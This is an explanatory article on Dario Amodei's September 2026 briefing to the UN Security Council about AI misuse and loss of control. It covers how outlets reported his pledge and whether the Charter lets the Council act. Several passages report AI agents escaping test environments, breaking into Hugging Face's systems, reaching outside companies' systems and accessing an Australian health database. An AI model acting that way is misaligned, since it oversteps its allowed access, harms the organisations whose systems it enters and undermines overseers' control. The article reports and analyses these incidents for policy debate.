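# Dario Amodei's briefing to the UN Security Council on AI misuse and loss of control, September 2026

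## The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

On 23 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, briefed the United Nations Security Council on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. He named two main risks, misuse by people and AI advancing beyond its developers' ability to control it, and proposed three kinds of international agreement to address them. He also said that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety requires. The other briefers were the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts and shares open AI models.

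Amodei is a physicist by training. He led research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and left with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic builds the Claude models and sells access to them, in direct competition with OpenAI. As its chief executive, Amodei sees the technology and its failures from the inside, often before outsiders do, but he is an awkward witness on AI risk because his company stands to gain or lose from the rules governments write.

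The most capable Claude models are frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The frontier models of 2023 are now far behind the frontier. Companies increasingly run such models as agents, which take actions by themselves over many steps, such as writing and running programs, rather than just answering one question as a chatbot would.

In this debate, misuse means deliberately using an AI model to cause harm, and the usual example is a biological weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside their developers' control and that regaining control is hard or impossible. If an agent breaks out of a test and engineers then shut it down, the incident meets only the first of these two conditions, so people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it was a loss of control.

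### The Council and its briefings

The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its 15 members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Stimson Center's *AI on the agenda* points out that this arrangement still reflects the world of 1945. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms. In September 2026 they were Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. A resolution needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto one on a matter of substance by voting against it. The two countries that lead in AI, the United States and China, both have a veto, so the Council can't adopt a resolution on AI that either of them firmly opposes.

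All 193 UN member states have one vote each in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. Its resolutions can only recommend what states should do, whereas the Security Council can in some circumstances bind them. In 2025 the Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of experts that Bengio co-chairs. The Council has nothing comparable. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists the lack of structured access to technical expertise first among the Council's gaps on AI. It adds that a dedicated AI body would need a consensus among the permanent members that does not exist.

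Briefings partly fill that gap. Rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure allows it to invite anyone it considers competent to supply information. In practice, the country that holds the presidency picks the guests and the other members accept them without objection. In the United Nations transcript of a September 2025 meeting, for example, the president proposes the invitations and notes that nobody objects. The guests speak, the members make their own statements, and the meeting closes. Briefers cannot vote or propose a text.

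A briefer's statements do not bind the Council, any state or the briefer. A chief executive who makes a promise in the chamber signs no treaty or contract, and the Council has no routine for checking later whether the company kept the promise.

A briefing may still matter. The same Center on International Cooperation paper argues that Council debates contribute slowly to customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states consistently do and accept as binding. When states repeat a phrase such as "meaningful human control" in debate after debate, contrary positions become harder to defend, and the phrase may end up in a treaty. A company executive can supply the phrase, but it gains legal weight only if governments start using it.

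### How France convened the meeting

The presidency of the Council rotates monthly among its members in English alphabetical order, and the president has wide latitude over what the Council discusses. France held the presidency in September 2026, and a notice for the United Nations' *Press Conference* (2026) on the month's programme names the French ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, as president. September is a good month to preside because heads of state and ministers come to New York late in the month for the General Assembly's high-level week, so a Council meeting can draw foreign ministers who would not otherwise make the trip. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate; five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier.

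News of the meeting came out about nine days beforehand in AFP's *Conselho de Segurança da ONU terá reunião sobre inteligência artificial* (2026). A day later, Journal du Net's *Le Conseil de sécurité de l'ONU devrait se réunir la semaine prochaine* (2026) said France was pressing AI as a priority at the UN while governments still disagreed about how to regulate it. The official theme was "Artificial Intelligence and International Security".

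Before a meeting like this, the Council president usually circulates a concept note explaining the purpose of the discussion. *Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to brief UN Security Council on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French note set two subjects: the malicious use of AI, and the risk of losing control of advanced models. Amodei went on to name the same two risks, but because the host had set the question, this is poor evidence that a company and a government had reached the same diagnosis separately. An unnamed European diplomat put more weight on the second subject. In *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*, a Reuters preview in The Jerusalem Post, the diplomat said the main aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of AI "losing control" in ways that affect the security of states.

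Recent events explain some of the Council's invitations. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI agents escaped their test environments during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Council invited both companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached outside systems during similar tests. Amodei was also an obvious person to invite. In an essay of 12 September, according to Stanciuc, he urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly and proposed that independent evaluators have continuous access to the leading labs. Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported the request. China's foreign ministry, asked about AI governance two days later, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

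Stanciuc reports that in the week before the meeting, the organisers had also asked Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to make statements. Neither was among the four briefers. The three companies that briefed the Council were all American, which is relevant when one of them proposes global rules.

The day before the meeting, a French official gave the speaking order, which The Brussels Times reported in *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) as Bengio, Altman, then Amodei and Delangue by video. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) covers the four in the same order. Photographs in the Chinese-language report by 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, show Bengio and Altman in the chamber and the other two on its screens. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, describe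 Delangue's connection as "glitchy".

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. All five permanent members spoke, but their representatives differed in rank. Britain, like France, was represented by its foreign minister, the United States by the White House science adviser, China by its ambassador to the UN, and Russia by a deputy ambassador.

### Earlier meetings on AI, and what was new

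The Council held no formal meeting on AI until July 2023, when Britain convened one during its presidency, a few months before hosting the first global summit on AI safety. The United States convened the second in December 2024. This count comes from the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation in New York that follows the Council's work. Members had also discussed AI in informal "Arria formula" meetings, which let them hear outside speakers off the Council's official record. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised one on AI and hate speech in December 2023.

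The first two formal meetings covered a wide range of topics. In July 2023, China warned that AI must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. The briefers were the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, the Chinese AI researcher Zeng Yi, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, chaired the December 2024 meeting. According to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*, it covered AI's opportunities as well as its challenges. The briefers included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University.

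South Korea made an open debate on AI the signature event of its Security Council presidency in September 2025. President Lee Jae Myung was to chair it, and Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Guterres, Bengio and the Stanford computer scientist Yejin Choi as the expected briefers. In an open debate, states outside the Council can ask to speak. The meeting ran under the agenda item "Maintenance of international peace and security", which covers subjects not tied to a single country or conflict.

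On 2 September 2026, three weeks before Amodei spoke, the Council held an informal interactive dialogue, a private and unofficial format, on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. The discussion focused on what AI could do for the Council's own work. The Center on International Cooperation considers this a potentially less contested starting point than regulating military AI.

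The meeting of 23 September had a narrower subject than any of these. Stanciuc attributes to Security Council Report the judgement that it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation repeated the point two weeks later, in wording so similar that the two probably count as one judgement. The Council had already met on AI risks more broadly. Reuters, in a preview carried by The Jerusalem Post, correctly dates its first meeting "on the risks of AI" to 2023, when those risks included censorship and much else. France proposed two items for the 2026 meeting, both about what the most capable models might do or help someone to do.

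That focus also set the meeting apart from most UN work on AI and security, much of which has dealt with weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how talks on autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York during 2025. Armed forces build and deploy such weapons to do harm. The models that Amodei and Altman sell are general-purpose commercial products, which can become a security problem even if no government intends any harm.

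Companies sent a co-founder in 2023 and a chief scientist in 2024. In 2026, the chief executives of two rival frontier developers briefed the same meeting. Both had already called for slower AI development, as ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) noted the day before.

Anthropic had given the Council much the same warning in July 2023, a week after it released Claude 2, a weak model by today's standards. Clark said then that governments could not leave the development of AI to private companies alone, for much the same two reasons that Amodei gave three years later: people could misuse the systems (a model that helps with biology might also help to build a biological weapon), and the systems could behave in ways their makers did not foresee or understand. His main request was for ways to test AI systems for dangerous abilities and flaws, since governments would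 otherwise have to rely on what the companies told them. But Clark was mostly describing what future models might do, to diplomats who were new to the subject. By September 2026 AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, and Anthropic itself had reported four cases. The 2023 speech counts slightly against a suspicion that Bengio raised in the chamber, that the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt. It shows that Anthropic was giving this warning when it had far less to sell and did not invent it for the 2026 meeting. The warning could still have served the company's interests both times, and only evidence about the risks themselves can show whether it was true.

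## What Amodei said and how it was reported

Amodei spoke third, by video link, after Bengio and Altman. None of the main news reports carries his whole speech, but together they are enough to reconstruct most of it. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), written for the technology site The Next Web, gives the fullest account, and Xinhua's report supplies missing details of his proposals. This reconstruction relies on press reports, not an official UN text, so the words between the quotations are the reporters' own, and the order of some passages is approximate.

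### The most important security issue

According to Stanciuc, Amodei called AI the most important global security issue. *Anthropic-Chef warnt vor KI als "Risiko für gesamte Menschheit"* (2026), from the German news channel n-tv, says in its summary that he called AI both a "global opportunity" and a "global threat", which reflects the balance of the speech better than most headlines did.

The ranking was a bold one to offer the Security Council, which deals with wars, in a week when Ukraine's president had come to New York to talk about a war in its fifth year. The support Stanciuc reports for it is a trend in what AI can do. A steep trend can show that a problem is growing fast, but not that it is already bigger than nuclear weapons.

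Amodei told the Council that four years earlier AI "could barely write a line of code" or solve a high-school maths problem. He said it now "writes most of the code at Anthropic".

Amodei's starting point is too low. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which went on general sale in June 2022, could already write short functions from a one-line description. The same month, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz et al., 2022) described Google's Minerva model, which got about half of a standard set of high-school math competition problems right when it made many attempts at each and gave its most common answer. So the best systems of 2022 could do a fair amount of what Amodei said AI could barely do. He might reply that hardly anyone had used them (ChatGPT came out that November) and that they failed constantly. The exaggeration makes AI's progress look somewhat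 faster than it was, though nobody seriously disputes that it was fast.

His claim about the present is sounder. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing, which Infobae described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in the month of the speech. It also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures suggest that "most" was an understatement, and they deserve more trust than a line in a speech because investors can sue over false statements in such filings.

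But writing code is only part of the work, and Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review what Claude writes. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. Writing "most of the code" is therefore far from running the company. But the same estimate for February was under 1%, and that increase supports Amodei's point about speed better than the line he chose.

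### A country of geniuses in a data center

If the trend held for another year or two, maybe less, AI would reach what Amodei has called "a country of geniuses in a data center". The phrase comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay he published in October 2024. The essay describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which can work by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, which could work alone or together at ten to a hundred times human speed.

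The number of AI copies matters as much as their intelligence. To a government used to dealing with individual brilliant advisers, millions of them in a company's building would look more like a new power. This is presumably why Amodei thought the image would suit the Security Council.

His dates have slipped a little. In the 2024 essay he thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026. In February 2025, in a statement after the AI summit in Paris, he expected it by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. His estimate at the September 2026 briefing, a year or two, means late 2027 or 2028. His central guess therefore moved about a year later in the nineteen months between Paris and the briefing, which is a small slip for a forecast of this kind, and his "maybe less" still allows for the older dates.

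The forecast also depends on the trend continuing. That condition appears in the body of Stanciuc's story but not in the line beneath the headline, which says only that AI "could reach" the goal within two years.

### The enzyme

As an example of AI's benefits, Amodei cited a discovery Anthropic had announced earlier that day. The company said Claude had discovered a new enzyme system with features like those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to cut DNA at a chosen place. According to Xinhua, Amodei told the Council that the discovery could be a new gene-editing mechanism with applications in gene therapy. Stanciuc notes that Amodei described the finding as preliminary.

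That caution has held up. When CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) came out in October, the system's function was still unknown and gene therapy was only a hope.

According to Anthropic, about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. This is the closest example in the speech to a small, working "country of geniuses", because many copies of one model worked in parallel on a scientific problem.

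Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, then questioned the finding's originality. He said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

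Mestre's point about guidance matters more for the speech than disputes over who found the result first. If Claude reached by itself a result that a specialist team had found earlier, the team would deserve credit for being first, but Claude's ability would be just as real. If people steered the agents to the right part of the databases, however, the episode shows that AI is a powerful tool for experts and is weaker evidence that it can do science unaided. Anthropic's answer about transcripts does not establish how much steering there was.

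The dispute began after the briefing, so the Council heard none of it. Amodei was presenting an announcement from the company he heads on the day of its release, though he did tell the Council that the result was preliminary.

### The risks, the promise and the proposals

Amodei then described two main risks: misuse, for example by bioterrorists who build biological weapons, and models that advance beyond their developers' ability to control them. On the second risk, Xinhua reported that he was particularly worried about AI capabilities accelerating beyond developers' control.

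Amodei argued that AI misuse and loss of control were both serious enough for the Council to address, and not only economic or technology ministries. His argument concerns both how large the dangers are and which officials should handle them. Someone could accept that AI might help a terrorist and still want health and technology ministries to deal with that risk.

In his most widely reported sentence, Amodei said that "if managed poorly", AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". He introduced the second half with "I even believe", which marks it as an opinion, and gave no probability or date. The Associated Press (AP), Reuters and The Next Web all quote the sentence, and their versions differ only by the word "that", so it is the best attested line in the speech.

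He then said that his own company, Anthropic, checks each of its models for dangerous abilities, for instance in biology or hacking, and publishes its risk reports. Developers usually run such tests, called capability evaluations, before releasing a model. Because Anthropic chooses the tests and writes up the results, the Council cannot independently judge from his statement how well the company checks for danger.

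Stanciuc next mentions the four cases in which Claude models reached the systems of outside companies during tests, but does not attribute the point to Amodei, so it may be the reporter's own addition. This matters because Amodei would be a better witness if he had volunteered his company's failures to the Security Council himself.

Amodei then pledged that Anthropic "will slow down as much as necessary" to make sure that "every successive AI technology that we release is actually safe".

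The promise commits Anthropic to less than it seems to. Amodei did not say whether the company would slow research or training, or delay release. Anthropic decides what counts as necessary and what counts as safe, so if it concludes that a model is safe on the original schedule, it can keep the promise without slowing down at all. The promise also covers only what Anthropic releases, while the four reported incidents happened during tests. The wording gives outsiders little to measure the company's later conduct against.

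Amodei also repeated the call he had made on 12 September for the industry to pace its development of frontier models. Finally, there were the proposals. Xinhua gives the clearest list:

- narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- evaluation and verification systems, so that states can assess what frontier models can do and check that others keep their commitments
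- common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss-of-control risks, with a system for notifying others of AI incidents that matter to global security

### What each news agency made of it

AP's first story and the version of AFP's story that ran in Taiwan gave nearly opposite impressions of what Amodei had done.

In AP's story, Borenstein and Peltz wrote that the heads of the AI firms had "pleaded with the United Nations" to save the world by somehow regulating the technology they were building. The story includes Amodei's warning and his proposals but not his pledge to slow down when necessary. Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社) relayed AFP's report in *Anthropic執行長：為確保AI安全 必要時將放慢腳步* (2026), which consists of the pledge and some remarks by Altman. It omits the two risks and everything Amodei asked of governments. The speech is worth debating because Amodei both asked governments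 to restrain his industry and promised to restrain himself, but each story reported only one of the two.

Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) opens with the possibility that AI could soon improve itself and escape human control. It quotes Amodei on the "risk to humanity" and gives more space to Altman and Bengio. In the table, "the opening" means the headline and first paragraphs, because many readers read no further.

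| Report | Led with | Both risks? | Proposals? | Slowdown pledge? | US objection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP, first version: Borenstein and Peltz | Executives pleading for regulation | Only within the proposals | Yes, without incident notification | No | Yes, quoted |
| Reuters | Executives briefing the Council amid fears of AI beyond human control | Only loss of control in the opening | Not in the opening | Not in the opening | A US–China divide in the opening, no US statement |
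| AFP, as relayed by 中央社 | The slowdown pledge | No | No | Yes, quoted | No |
| Xinhua, in English | Calls for stronger governance and cooperation | Yes | Yes, all three | No | No |
| Xinhua, in Chinese: 尚 and 谭 | The Council's discussion of AI risks and regulation | No | No | No | Yes, in part |
| The Next Web: Stanciuc | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI-made bioweapons | Yes | The bioweapons ban, in the lead | Yes, quoted | Not in the opening |

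A gap in the table does not necessarily mean that the agency that wrote the story left something out, because newspapers and other agencies cut wire copy to length. AFP's reporters may well have included the risks and proposals that 中央社 omitted, but readers in Taipei still did not get them from the 中央社 report.

Xinhua's English story gives Amodei three paragraphs and sets out his proposals better than any other report, but it doesn't mention any government's reply, including the United States' opposition to new global rules. The Chinese story covers what the ministers and ambassadors said, including the American opposition, but leaves out Amodei's proposals. It mentions him only in a sentence saying that all four briefers agreed that rapid AI development brings risks and regulatory challenges.

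Reports differed even on the American objection. AP quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". 尚 and 谭 included only the part about a pause. They left out the objection to global governance, which was his answer to Amodei, whose proposals were mostly about agreements, testing and verification.

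AP's first story also omits Bengio, who spoke first and was the only briefer who did not run an AI company. It mentions Delangue only for his glitchy connection. According to Xinhua, he warned against fear-based narratives about AI, including science-fiction imagery. The story leaves out that warning but reports that the French foreign minister compared AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

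AP also put the briefing next to a lot of material about autonomous weapons. It included Guterres on "killer robots" and Ukraine's president on the battlefield, both of whom had spoken in New York that week, and a Russian drone strike that had killed three people in August. Neither the French host nor Amodei had chosen autonomous weapons as the subject, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that he had come to talk about armed drones.

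The Next Web covered the meeting twice within an hour. Stanciuc's earlier story led with Bengio, who told the Council that AI companies themselves admit catastrophic risks and called for licensing of frontier AI. The later story led with Amodei and the bioweapons ban. It described Amodei's request in detail, but someone who read only that story might miss that another briefer had just asked for something much stricter. A regulator could refuse permission under a licensing system, but none of Amodei's three proposals, as Xinhua lists them, gives anyone that power over Anthropic.

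### How a conditional promise became a slowdown

The wording of Amodei's pledge changed as newsrooms reported it, though some reports stayed close to the original. NDTV's *"Will Slow Down As Much As Necessary", Says Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported that Amodei promised to slow down "where needed" to ensure the safety of new releases. The headline in 中央社 translates as "To ensure AI safety, will slow its pace when necessary". Both are, if anything, slightly weaker than what he said, because "as much as necessary" suggests that some slowing will be needed, whereas "when necessary" leaves open that none will be.

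*Nous allons ralentir autant que nécessaire* (2026), in the Haitian newspaper Le Nouvelliste, says that Anthropic will slow "the pace of development" of its AI, though Amodei had not specified what would slow. The article also describes the pledge as the first time he had committed to slow down unilaterally, since earlier in the month he had called for the big AI companies to slow down together and they had not yet done so. Few other reports gave this useful context, but "committed to slow down" is firmer than "will slow down as much as necessary". Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) reports that Altman made a similar promise at the same meeting, saying that OpenAI had slowed its development unilaterally in the past and would do so again.

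The Chinese company NetEase published a version without the condition. The headline of 网易科技's *Anthropic的CEO：由于安全的缘故，公司将放慢AI的研发进度* (2026) means "Anthropic's CEO: for safety reasons, the company will slow its AI research and development". The story repeats the claim in much the same words, then treats the slowdown as business news, because Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach a trillion dollars.

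| | What slows | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's words | Not specified | As much as the safety of each release requires |
| 中央社 | The company's pace, in general | When necessary |
| Le Nouvelliste | The pace of AI development | As much as necessary |
| 网易科技 | AI research and development | None |

There is no sign that NetEase worked from the Haitian article, and each newsroom probably interpreted the same few words independently. Translation didn't require NetEase to replace Amodei's vague wording with its own interpretation. 中央社 kept the vagueness in Chinese by using an idiom for slowing one's steps, and Le Nouvelliste's headline kept it in French.

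The choice affects how readers would later judge Amodei. If Anthropic's research sped up while its safety testing before each release got longer, NetEase's readers would conclude that he had misled the Security Council, while 中央社's readers could reasonably think that he had kept his promise. They would be judging him by different promises, only one of which he made.

NetEase's article made similar small changes to other parts of the speech, each of which made Amodei sound more definite than he was. It turned "a risk to humanity as a whole" into an "existential risk", which usually means extinction or something as permanent, and it presented the enzyme as a concrete achievement, leaving out the word "preliminary". It also extended the proposed ban to chemical weapons as well as biological ones, and included a safety "certification system" that is not in Xinhua's or AP's account of the proposals.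 The article did better than several of its rivals in telling readers that President Trump had rejected international coordination on AI as a "globalist conspiracy".

### Smaller slips, and a second look at the motive

AP's summary of the proposals is also garbled. According to both its first version and the update that ran as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Amodei wants common standards "for testing and for loss of control and misuse". It is unclear what a standard for misuse would be. In Xinhua's clearer wording, the standards are for testing models for those two risks. Open Magazine included incident reporting, which AP had omitted, but left verification out of its opening summary.

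AP also wrote that Amodei and Altman both called for the world to keep the power of AI from concentrating in one company or country. Open Magazine quotes Altman saying this, and Xinhua attributes the warning about concentrated power to Bengio. Amodei may have said something similar, but it's safer to look for a quotation before crediting him with it.

*AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards* (Swartz, 2026) called the meeting an "emergency" session. It was not one, since the plan had been public for about nine days, and The Brussels Times and ABC News had both previewed the meeting the day before. The Council typically holds emergency meetings within days of an attack or a coup, so the word suggests that something had just gone wrong, but the best-known incident behind the invitations, the break-in at Hugging Face, had happened two months earlier.

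Swartz and AP both wrote that the executives "testified", which makes the event sound like a hearing in the US Congress, where lying is a crime. The Council has no comparable penalty for guests who lie to it. The Brussels Times mistakenly called Bengio the vice-chair of the UN's scientific panel, when he is its co-chair.

The updated AP story added remarks by China's ambassador, Fu Cong, who warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and urged countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and run. With this addition, the story showed that Amodei faced resistance from both of the countries whose agreement he most needed, and for different reasons.

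Five days after the meeting, AP published a more sceptical story. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts, analysts and former government evaluators told AP that the two companies appeared to be courting public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules in an unregulated market. AP's first story had not raised this suspicion. It quoted the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, who said of the executives, "We cannot ignore them because they are right."

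The suspicion fits the pledge well, since Anthropic would judge its own slowdown. It fits the proposals less well, because a company that only wanted to write its own rules would have little reason to ask governments to test its models and check its promises, unless it expected to have a large say in how they did so.

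## Whether the two risks belong before the Security Council

Written out in full, Amodei's argument that the Council should address misuse and loss of control goes roughly like this:

1. People could use AI to do grave harm, and developers could lose control of AI that then does grave harm.
2. The harm could cross borders, so no country can protect itself alone.
3. Harm on that scale can threaten international peace and security.
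4. The Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security.
5. The Council can add something that ministries and other UN bodies cannot.
6. So the Council should attend to both risks.

Step 5 is the premise Amodei left unstated. He argued from how serious the risks are, but step 6 doesn't follow from seriousness alone. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, and nobody takes them to the Security Council, because it has nothing to contribute to road safety. Crossing borders isn't enough either. The 2008 financial crisis spread to nearly every country, and governments took it to the G20.

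Bengio supported step 2 at the same meeting when he said, according to Xinhua, that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI. That is a reason for countries to cooperate, but not necessarily through the Council. Even if steps 1 and 2 are true, the argument still depends on whether these harms count as threats to peace, which is a legal question, and on whether the Council would be useful, which is mostly a question about its record.

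### What the Charter allows

Article 24 of the United Nations Charter gives the Council "primary responsibility" for peace and security. That responsibility is not exclusive, and the Charter doesn't tie it to particular weapons. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) describes the Charter as technology-neutral, because its main rules concern an act's effects, whatever the means used. The Council can exercise this responsibility in three quite different ways, and Amodei's word "address" could cover any of them.

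The Security Council can discuss a matter even if a permanent member objects, because holding a meeting is a procedural question and Article 27 of the UN Charter gives permanent members no veto over those. When governments drafted the Charter in San Francisco in 1945, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China jointly declared that no single member could stop the Council from considering a dispute or situation. France could therefore hold its meeting in September 2026 whatever the United States thought of global AI rules.

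Under Article 34, the Council can also investigate any dispute, or any situation that "might lead to international friction", to determine whether it is likely to endanger peace if it continues. An AI incident could lead to such a dispute. The Center on International Cooperation reports that on the day Amodei spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. If this had caused a dispute between Australia and the United States, Australia could have brought it to the Council under Article 35.

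But the same four powers argued in 1945 that the veto should apply to investigations, because an investigation could start a chain of events ending in enforcement. In principle, Article 27 would prevent a party to a dispute, such as the United States in the Australian example, from using its veto, because it requires parties to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement. The Council has rarely enforced that rule, though, and members can avoid it by calling the matter a "situation", which has no parties.

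The third and strongest act is to declare a threat to the peace under Article 39, which allows the Council to use its enforcement powers under Chapter VII of the Charter. Under Article 41 it can order measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations or "means of communication", a phrase some lawyers think would cover computer networks. Article 25 obliges every member state to carry out the Council's decisions.

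A declaration would also weaken an obvious American defence. Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except for enforcement under Chapter VII, and US regulation of a company in San Francisco appears to be such a matter. Even under Chapter VII, the Council's orders would go to governments. It would have to order the United States to compel Anthropic to act, and the United States could veto that order.

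The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. Security Council Report calls such determinations political rather than strictly legal, so in practice a threat is whatever nine members agree to call one, provided no permanent member votes against. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* lists Article 39 among the Council's gaps on AI because the Council has hardly begun to work out when AI would meet its test. The law therefore allows step 3 but does not establish it.

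France had its own reasons for thinking that AI met the standard. At the meeting, it argued that AI makes it easier to acquire dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, in biology, chemistry and hacking. That argument covers only misuse. A month later, Barrot, the French foreign minister, addressed loss of control in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). He writes that France judged the risk grave enough for the Council because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had acted outside the limits their designers set, and that it would be naive to think governments know about every such incident.

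### Misuse and Resolution 1540

For misuse there is a good precedent. In April 2004 the Council unanimously adopted the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which affirms that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council ordered all states to do three things:

- give no support to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, that try to get these weapons
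- pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use them, or to help others do so
- set up controls over the weapons and "related materials", including physical protection and export controls

The Council was in effect legislating for the whole world, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention binds only the states that join it. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that the Council had moved faster than treaty-making usually does. The resolution came about seven months after President George W. Bush asked for one in September 2003.

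The resolution already covers most of Amodei's example of misuse, a bioterrorist with an AI model. It requires states to prohibit the bioterrorist's project, whatever tools the bioterrorist uses, but it is unclear whether they must also control the model. The resolution's definition of "related materials" includes technology that could be used to design or produce biological weapons, provided that a treaty or arrangement covers it or that a state has put it on a national control list. A government that listed the weights of a dangerous model (the file of numbers that determines how the model behaves) would arguably take on a duty to secure them, while a government that listed nothing could argue that it had no such duty. The United States listed the weights of some very capable models for export control in January 2025, but announced that May, before companies had to comply, that it would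 drop the rule.

This makes step 5 more concrete. The Council could require all states at once to extend their controls to AI models that give real help with biological weapons. No ministry can do that, nor can the General Assembly. It wouldn't need a new institution, because states already report on what they have done to the Resolution 1540 committee, which is made up of the Council's members. The Council set up the committee for two years and has kept renewing it, including for ten years in 2022. The Center on International Cooperation argues that using existing mechanisms is the most realistic course for the Council on AI generally, and this committee looks like the best candidate.

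There are two reasons to expect less from a similar resolution on AI. First, Chatham House warned in 2004 that the earlier resolution's effect would depend largely on whether states carried it out everywhere, and governments that have nobody who can test an AI model would struggle to carry out an order to regulate them. Second, the United States wrote the first draft of the 2004 resolution, but in 2026 its representative argued to the Council against new global governance.

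### Loss of control

Resolution 1540 is much less useful for loss of control. It defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority. A company that legally trains a model in California is hardly what the drafters had in mind, and an escaped AI agent would fit the word "entity" poorly. Loss of control could also happen without anyone trying to build a weapon. The Council could still reuse the resolution's form, which makes each government answerable for what private parties do on its territory, but it would need to write new content and avoid a veto.

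A disease outbreak looks more similar, because it spreads across borders and nobody intends it. In September 2014 the Council determined in Resolution 2177 that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. According to The Global Observatory, this was the first time the Council had called a health issue such a threat, and a record 134 countries co-sponsored the resolution. So the Council can find a threat to the peace where there is no enemy, which is the main thing a defender of Amodei has to show.

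The rest of the comparison is weaker. Liberia, Guinea and Sierra Leone wanted the Council's attention, and the resolution mostly called on other states to send help and lift travel bans. Ebola had also killed more than 2,500 people by then. The AI incidents of summer 2026 involved stolen data and break-ins, and Amodei was asking the Council to act before anything comparable happened. Ebola therefore isn't a precedent for acting early. Security Council Report makes a fair argument for doing so, which is that the dangers of a new technology may become plain only once people use it everywhere, when they are harder to contain.

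COVID-19 is a closer precedent, because the outbreak began inside a permanent member. The Council did not adopt Resolution 2532 until July 2020, more than three months after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic, largely because the United States and China were arguing over whether to mention the WHO. In the resolution, the Council called the pandemic "likely to endanger" peace, which is weaker than calling it a threat. It asked warring parties for a ceasefire but did not order China to do anything about the source of the outbreak.

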